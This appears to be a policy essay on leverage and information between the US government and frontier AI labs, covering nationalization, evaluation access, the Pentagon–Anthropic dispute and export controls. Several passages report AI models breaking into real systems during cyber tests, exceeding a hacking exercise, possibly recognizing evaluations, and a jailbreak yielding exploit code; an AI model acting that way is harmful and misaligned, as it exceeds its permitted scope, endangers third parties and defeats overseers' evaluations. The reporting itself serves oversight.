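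The theory fits the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, though some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none.

The evidence outside mining and oil is much weaker. High-technology manufacturers mostly kept their bargaining power, because host countries wanted their future technology as well as what they had already brought. For foreign carmakers in Mexico, the pattern was reversed. The government was strongest before they entered the market, and the companies gained power as local suppliers came to depend on them.

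Like mines, a frontier company's data centres have to be paid for in advance and can't be moved. But the labs rent most of their computing, so the property a state could use as leverage would often belong to Amazon or Oracle. Staff are much harder to keep in place, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. jhallard notes that researchers move between labs at will, although those on work visas have less freedom.

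Models are like the manufacturers' technology. jhallard estimates that a model the government took by force would fall behind the frontier within three months. The government needs the next model more than the current one, and only a working lab can supply it. So the bargain mostly doesn't become obsolete for models as it does for buildings, at least while progress stays this fast. If progress stalled, threatening to seize a lab's best model would work about as well as threatening to seize a copper mine.

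Vernon's companies could also call on a government stronger than the one they were bargaining with, which an American lab in a dispute with Washington cannot do. Eden and colleagues recount that when Canada tried to take more control of its oil industry, the foreign oil companies got the United States government to take their side and moved their rigs out of the country.

### Why neither side can bind itself

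A company may decide not to build a secure data centre for classified work if it expects the government to tighten the terms once the money is spent. Economists call this the hold-up problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, it is most serious in industries that depend on long-run investment, such as electricity and telecommunications.

Companies also have a reason to hide how well they are doing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Market power and regulation* (2014) describes a "ratchet effect" when a regulator can sign only short contracts. If a firm performs well, the regulator learns that it could manage with less and makes the next contract tougher. A firm that foresees this holds back. In the safeguards example, a low-cost company that admits its real cost gives up 20 in every later round. A lab might therefore exaggerate a safeguard's difficulty even when it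 had no objection to providing it. Laffont and Tirole advise a regulator in this position to use weaker incentives and learn the firm's costs gradually.

A firm promise not to change the terms would solve both problems, but the government can't easily make one. Laffont and Tirole mention changes of administration as one reason. A new president can drop a predecessor's informal agreement with a lab. A statute lasts longer, but Congress can repeal it. Even under a binding long-term contract, both sides can agree to renegotiate, and a company that expects renegotiation will adjust its behavior from the start.

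Companies have similar trouble keeping promises. A new chief executive can abandon an old pledge, and a competitor's release can make it too expensive to keep. A lab also can't say for certain what its next model will be able to do, so a promise about that model is partly a guess. This probably favours short deals in which both sides deliver at about the same time. For longer deals, each side needs a third party that would make the other side worse off for breaking the agreement, as Kennecott's allies did. For an AI company, that might be a court, an allied government or a large cloud provider.

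### What the government can use

Procurement is the simplest way for the government to influence a lab. A federal contract brings revenue and access to classified work, and the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk showed that the government can also put pressure on a company's other customers. But a lab with strong private sales can survive losing its federal contracts. In jhallard's imagined confrontation, a lab that loses its first fight with the Pentagon comes out "bruised but intact" and keeps doing business with private companies.

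Export controls are faster, as the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models showed, but they also harm the industry Washington wants to lead. The Cairo Review points out that foreign customers who see American models disappear without explanation have more reason to use Chinese open-weight models.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, when the government needed steel and ships. Among other powers, it lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act in an executive order that required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters. President Trump later revoked that order. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic change its terms of service.

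The act probably works better for obtaining an existing model than for changing one. jhallard writes that it is unclear whether the government can compel a company to make a new product, even an ordinary one. If a model has learned in training to refuse certain military tasks, a version without the refusals is arguably a new product, and officials would struggle to specify it. jhallard also disclaims any legal expertise and simply assumes that the government would win in the end, so this analysis doesn't show that the act settles the matter.

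The government can also speed up or delay the power connections, building permits and visas that the companies need, but the effects are slow because chip deliveries and construction take months or years. In jhallard's view, this kind of selective regulation can cripple an uncooperative lab but does little to make a cooperative one more capable.

Antitrust law gives the government both a threat and something to offer. An investigation takes up executives' time and can hold up a merger, though the government eventually has to convince a judge, which may take years. The government could also reassure companies, which worry that joint safety pledges might break the same law.

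### What the companies can use

A lab can refuse to sell a model, delay it or limit it to chosen partners. This is the lab's strongest lever when it is well ahead, but it gives up revenue in the meantime and keeps the leverage only until a competitor catches up. Muthoo's point about empty threats applies here, because a lab that needs to sell its new model to pay for the next one can't convincingly threaten to keep it off the market for long.

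Expertise gives a company longer-lasting bargaining power. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations, according to The Cairo Review, and an agency that relies on such people would find it hard to replace them in the middle of an operation. The government can reduce this dependence by hiring its own specialists or using more than one lab, and its staff also learn by working beside the company's engineers. Vernon thought host countries caught up with foreign companies this way, but AI changes so quickly that what staff learned a year ago may not help much.

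A lab can more easily refuse the government's terms if it has other buyers. Domestic businesses and consumers are the safest of these, because the government can use export controls to cut off foreign customers. The lab's cloud providers are less dependable allies than they seem, because they have their own relations with Washington to protect. Public reports cited by The Cairo Review suggest that Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud providers, warned officials about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5.

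A lab's investors include some of the largest companies in the country, and they protect it because its failure would hurt them. In jhallard's scenario, the government rescues Anthropic because its collapse would spread through the cloud industry. But political risk scares off new investors and leaves the lab short of money long before anyone considers a rescue, so its existing investors may press it to settle with the government.

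Public opinion affects a lab's bargaining position mostly through staff and customers. A lab that takes a popular stand can recruit better and make its position harder to abandon. But it can't rely on public support, because one serious accident involving its models would turn many of the same people against it.

### Soft nationalization

A government can gradually gain control over a company without taking ownership of it, a process often called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review argues that this is already under way in the United States and expects it to proceed in stages. The government first demands model evaluations and reports on incidents and computing clusters. It then attaches conditions to training runs and releases. Later it brings the labs into classified development and claims priority in using their hardware. It would consider outright nationalization only if these measures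 failed or a crisis struck.

This could speed up if a model shows plainly dangerous abilities, officials learn about a major advance too late, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or there is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. Some politicians are already preparing. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

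The government is gaining control over AI labs, but the word "nationalization" makes some fairly ordinary measures sound drastic. Drug companies have to report their test results and wait for approval, yet people don't usually say the state has nationalized them. Testing and incident reports are regulation, even when a company agrees to them under pressure. "Nationalization" starts to fit when officials choose a lab's projects, customers or executives. By that standard, the June export order came close for a few weeks, but most of what CAISI does is far from it.

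A full takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and constitutional law that would be hard to settle quickly, according to The Cairo Review. The more interesting objection is that a takeover would destroy what the government wanted. jhallard argues that frontier research has no written recipe, and that much of a lab's knowledge exists only in the habits and judgment of a few hundred people. The government can replace the chief executive, but it can't make researchers work eighty-hour weeks. In the scenario, a lab forced to retrain its model slows down, then loses several senior people, then finds it harder to raise money. The government provides loans and security clearances, which slow the work further, and it ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

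The scenario is invented, and its author comes from the industry it would protect, but some evidence supports it. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, as of early 2026, had not caught up, which suggests that a lab needs more than computers and famous researchers to succeed. The Cairo Review argues that China's government, which has far more power over its companies, also has reason to avoid seizing them, because a nationalized lab could lose its best people and fall behind.

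This argument has two good replies. First, scientists don't always leave when the state takes charge. Many of the world's best physicists worked under an army general on the Manhattan Project because they thought the war required it, and AI researchers might do the same if they thought a crisis required it. Second, the argument applies only to a government that wants better models, since one that wanted to stop a dangerous model would not mind if the lab slowed down.

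The threat of seizure can be useful even if seizure itself would be wasteful. If a takeover in the first invented example would leave the company with 10 instead of 40 and the government with nothing instead of 20, the formula gives the company 55 and the government 45. The government gets more than its original 40 because the takeover would hurt the company more. But the company has to believe that the government would go through with it, and the threat becomes less credible to the labs as officials become more convinced by jhallard's argument.

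Labs may become easier for governments to coerce as they automate their research. In an essay from early 2026, jhallard writes that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would look more like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of experience managing. The labs have since handed more of their research to their own models. Expecting this to continue gives a government a reason to wait and a lab a reason to get its terms in writing soon.

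## What would a government need to know about each company?

A government deciding whether to settle with a lab now or wait has to know how much of the lab's research its models already do. It can't learn this by examining the product. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that regulators can buy a car, take it apart and use public science to predict how it will perform. They can't do the same with a frontier model, so most of what governments know about these models is what the labs have chosen to disclose.

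### What to know, and what it helps decide

| What officials would need to know | Decisions it informs |
|---|---|
| What the company's models can do, including those that only its staff use | Whether to ask for a delay or limits on access, and whom to warn |
| Its safeguards, and how they fail | Which uses and customers to accept |
| How well it protects its weights from theft | Whether to share secrets with it or give it classified work |
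| How much computing power it has, and what it uses it for | Whether to help with permits and power, and whether a promise to slow down is real |
| How fast its research is becoming automated | How soon an agreement will need revising |
| Who can release or halt a model | Whom to call in an emergency, and whose promise counts |
| Its finances and investors | How hard the government can press, and what to offer |
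| How it has behaved under pressure | How much of what it promises to verify |

Some of these facts are hard to establish even with the company's help. A lab often doesn't sell its most capable model. On 15 July 2026, the cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's best model was one it called Model 2, which the public could not use. An official who followed only product launches would have missed it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Markus Brinsa suggests that a more useful date to watch is the day most of a lab's employees get access to a new model.

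A safeguard can fail without anyone at the company noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and changed an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. Officials therefore need to ask whether a safeguard works today and how the company would find out if it stopped working.

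Computing power used to be a fairly good guide to what a lab could build. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators could monitor the industry by tracking pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because it needed so many scarce chips. Labs then found that they could also improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and a threshold based on training does not count that extra computation. Officials now need to know how a lab divides its chips between training, serving customers and its own research.

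The finances are becoming easier to follow now that Anthropic has filed for a share listing and investors and officials can read its accounts. But a prospectus won't show who would win an internal argument about delaying a profitable model, and a listing makes the outcome matter more. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous.

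Informed people disagree most about a company's past conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts an exchange between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei about Anthropic's record. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, backing California's safety law and refusing the Pentagon's terms. Calvin's list included Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It also included a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, telling Congress that incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems were best understood as a misconfiguration. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. An official could reasonably conclude from both lists that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but that someone should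 still check what it tells the government.

### What companies publish

A company's published safety report is the easiest source for a government to obtain. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers the company's internal models, how it monitors them and how it protects their weights. It came out a month after its cut-off date, and Anthropic decided what to leave out.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has repeatedly compared Anthropic's reports with evidence the public can't see. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR objected to the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mainly on other evidence, including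 its own tests.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's argument that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

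Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

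Why METR agreed matters more to a government than the fact that it agreed. If the models are safe because their capabilities are still limited, that reassurance lasts only until the next model arrives, and officials should ask for better monitoring before then. Someone who had read only the public version would have had less reason to ask for it.

### What an outsider can learn from inside

METR had much closer access to Anthropic for a separate study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate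 on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Progress that used to take a year would take six months at double the rate, about nine months at 1.3 times and four months at three times, so an agreement that officials revise once a year could fall well behind the models it covers.

Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Both statements can be true, but an official would prepare differently after reading the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though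 it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Even this access had limits. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That reason is believable, since rivals would want the details of how a lab speeds up its research, but it would apply much less to a report that only officials could read.

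Outside requests can also lead a company to discover problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting records for METR noticed a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. An official who had asked for a count in July would therefore have received an honest but wrong answer. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

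Since 15 October, six METR staff have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company computers and desks. The journalist Akinai (2026), who reported the arrangement in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Studying several labs at once lets an evaluator see whether one lab's problem is common to the industry.

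### What government testers can see

Testing agreements let the government examine a model directly. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*, the agreements were meant to let the agency assess the risks and capabilities of ChatGPT and Claude. They were voluntary, so either company could have withdrawn.

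The terms CAISI agreed with five companies in May 2026 cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings. CAISI passes its findings to a task force that includes the intelligence agencies. The blog post *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (stephenvantran.pages.dev) interprets the terms as a change from model-by-model access to a standing arrangement. The testers concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and also look for hidden behaviour in foreign systems.

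With the usual safeguards off, testers can find out what a model can do, not only what a customer could get from it. Some of these tests need a government, because an AI company isn't allowed to see all the classified information needed to check a model's answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that CAISI and the national laboratories use classified data to assess chemical and biological risks, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

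Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that hands-on testing can also reveal dangers nobody was looking for. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with the safeguards off and a live internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings in August and stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests.

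Testing a model still doesn't provide most of the information in the table above. CAISI sees only the version it receives, and only while it has access. It doesn't see how widely the company's staff use a stronger model, or whether anyone reads the alarms from the company's monitoring. Test results can also be misleading. Anthropic's Risk Report lists among its limitations that models may have hidden abilities and may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

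The American results are also mostly secret. According to the same blog post, there is no public list of the models CAISI has evaluated, and no statute requires CAISI to tell Congress what it finds. Secrecy makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it also means Congress and the public can't easily tell whether CAISI found a problem and the company fixed it, or whether CAISI had too little time to look.

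### Examiners, staff, rivals and spies

Amodei has proposed that every frontier company admit permanent outside evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors represent the state, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Examiners with similar legal powers would not need an AI company's consent, and could demand the records that Anthropic was free to refuse METR. They would need to be skilled enough to know which records to ask for, and could still misread what they found.

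Hadfield favours a lighter legal duty, a national registry of frontier models. Under the proposal, which she first made in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, developers would tell the government about each model's size, training data, test results and known dangers. They wouldn't have to meet any standard, but they would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries. Because the information would stay confidential, developers would have much less reason to redact it. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration. The registry would miss problems that the developer had missed, as Anthropic missed its fourth incident.

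Staff exchanges are better for learning how a company works. An official who spent a year at a lab would learn whose objections can stop a launch, which is rarely written down. But the official would know that lab much better than the others, and might hope to be hired by it. Exchanges in the other direction, such as Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, teach the agency a lot about the product but probably much less about the company's internal disputes.

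Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided to hide. CSET wants a secure line for employees to tell CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security if their company is breaking its public commitments. It cites an open letter from current and former lab employees, who argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they worry about aren't illegal. CSET also suggests paying whistleblowers, since speaking up can end a career. But employees usually know only their own part of a company, and a government that waits for them will tend to hear about problems late.

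A company's rivals know where to look for problems in its models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that in the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's public models for problems the developer's own tests might have missed. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, so the results were not simply self-serving. A private tip to officials deserves more suspicion. Amazon's warning about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 led to the June export order, when the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was. One source quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* said that such a standard might have made the order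 unnecessary.

Intelligence agencies are most useful for studying foreign labs and the thieves who target American ones. American law restricts spying on American companies, and a lab that caught its own government doing it would probably stop cooperating. Sharing intelligence with the lab works better, because the agencies know which foreign services want its weights and the lab knows what the attempts to steal them look like from inside. Officials would learn a lot about the company's security this way, but little about its other plans.

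### When the companies told the government first

In December 2026 the US government depended on two companies to tell it about a national security problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, the companies promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

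The government's warning to the public three days earlier had not been very clear. In its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint notice, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings unsettled markets for much of the week, and the labs and officials then coordinated their statements to restore calm.

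Voluntary disclosure worked here, in that officials learned of the weaknesses before the public did. But the companies withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported them. The companies also had to judge for themselves how serious a finding was. In July, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic was probably sensible to distinguish them from attacks that did.

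The companies had little reason to keep quiet about the December findings. Their own systems were at risk, and the discovery showed how capable their models were. A lab a few weeks away from selling shares would have much more to lose by reporting evidence that its main product was dangerous. The cryptography case therefore gives only weak evidence about whether officials would hear in time about a problem that was the company's own fault.

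### Who would do the work

CAISI has too little money for its existing work. Axios put its operating budget at $15 million in the summer of 2026, while ABC News gave a figure of $10 million in November. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated CAISI would need to carry out the president's AI action plan. CAISI had about 30 staff in May, and according to a calculation on stephenvantran.pages.dev, keeping up with five companies would mean evaluating a model roughly every two weeks.

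Money alone wouldn't fill the jobs. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. Some of the jobs don't require an AI doctorate, since accountants can read a lab's finances and security engineers can inspect its defences. But an agency also needs some people who can tell when a lab's explanation of its own model doesn't make sense.

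METR's study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to cover one item in the table at one company. Doing as much for all eight items at five companies would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or some two dozen people working full time for a year. That would occupy most of CAISI's staff and leave almost nobody to test models, but a team of that size is small by federal government standards. The estimate is crude, because finances probably take less time than safeguards and METR already knew the field well. Still, it suggests that the government could learn about the frontier companies in detail if it can hire the people.

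### Does knowing a company well mean depending on it?

People who spend months inside a company need its cooperation, make friends there and may start to see problems as its staff do. The blogger SE Gyges makes this case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

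METR's record since Gyges wrote in September is some evidence against the worry about friendship. In October it criticized Anthropic's evidence while its staff were working in the company's offices, and in November it reported how much the company had redacted. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish its conclusions but Anthropic decides which evidence may go with them, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Government examiners with a legal right to enter would not need an invitation, though some might still go easy on a lab where they hoped to work.

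A government that knows little about the companies also depends on them, and is less likely to notice. In June officials relied on Amazon to tell them about a flaw in Anthropic's model, and in December they relied on two labs to tell them about flaws in the country's cryptography. Amazon sells its own AI models, and officials who couldn't measure the flaw themselves had little to check its account against. Officials who know the labs well can at least compare what they are told with what they know, particularly if different officials study different labs and check each other's work. That protection weakens if all the labs share a blind spot, or if all the officials learned the subject from the same few companies.

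## What happened when Washington dealt with one company at a time?

In 2026 the federal government negotiated with Anthropic over military contracts, with the leading labs over early access to their models, and with Anthropic and OpenAI over whether the public could use particular models. The military negotiation failed, and the two sides are still in court over it. The other negotiations ended in arrangements that officials and companies describe quite differently.

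### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which conflicted with both prohibitions. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, but the company refused on the 26th. These details come from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

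Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon said it couldn't depend on a supplier whose "ideological" views might lead it to cut off service at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually ends the contract. Hegseth went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

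These extra steps gave the Pentagon most of its leverage. Losing a $200 million contract could hardly hurt a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but losing other customers could. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and it now says the designation has cost it billions. Still, the May valuation came two months after the designation, so investors evidently didn't expect the damage to be fatal.

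Anthropic had leverage because the military already used Claude and needed time to replace it. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and required Anthropic to keep supplying it until then, while forbidding other contractors to use it. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court. In May the government's lawyers were still defending the label while other officials tried to work out how to use Mythos against cyber threats. But this kind of leverage shrinks every month, and the Pentagon could wait because OpenAI was ready to supply models for classified use.

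Hegseth had relied on two statutes (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026), so the company sued in two courts on the same day in March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month, and on 28 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

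The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case went on, because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want judges managing the military's technology during a war. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the designation and rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

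Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different laws. But they conflict on whether a company that rejects the government's terms is exercising its rights or creating a security risk, and that question matters to every company that bargains with Washington.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work. After one of Anthropic's victories in California, Undersecretary Emil Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.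 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic's case was still open in November.

### A voluntary review on secret terms

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court, other officials were trying to get early access to new models so they could test any that matched Mythos's hacking ability before attackers could use them. The companies wanted to know in advance which models the government would ask to see.

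Officials disagreed about how restrictive and mandatory the scheme should be, which delayed it for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew one version after technology executives had already gathered for the signing. A draft had provided for a 90-day review. The order Trump signed on 2 June provides for up to 30 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

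The order's classified tests measure a model's cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. The developer and the government jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get a reviewed model before everyone else.

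The clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" limits only what officials can do under the order. It leaves their powers under other laws alone, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict two Anthropic models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that declines to take part might be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

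Officials had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. The White House announced that they had finished on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so the administration chose to keep the framework private.

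On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms attended, according to two Fortune reports, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The companies agreed to the arrangement, but accounts differ on how involved they were in writing it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people who said those three and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting.

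Nolan pieced together some of the contents from reports and from a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though neither phrase has a clear definition. Developers are to submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff may face limits on using it. Those limits would matter because labs often use a new model internally well before they release it.

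Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, but some worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that concern Washington most.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Thierer had earlier described informal arrangements as the normal way to govern new technologies, but he expected this one to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

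Secrecy about the tests is fairly easy to defend, since disclosing them could show foreign intelligence services what American officials can and can't detect. Secrecy about the rules on confidentiality, deadlines and the choice of trusted partners is much harder to defend. A small lab that wasn't at the meeting can't tell whether the framework covers its next model, and outsiders can't check whether later releases have followed it.

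### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Amazon's warning to officials was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Bove cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

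The Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. Its ban on foreign nationals covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The ban took effect immediately, so the company had no time to find a way to check nationality and suspended both models for everyone.

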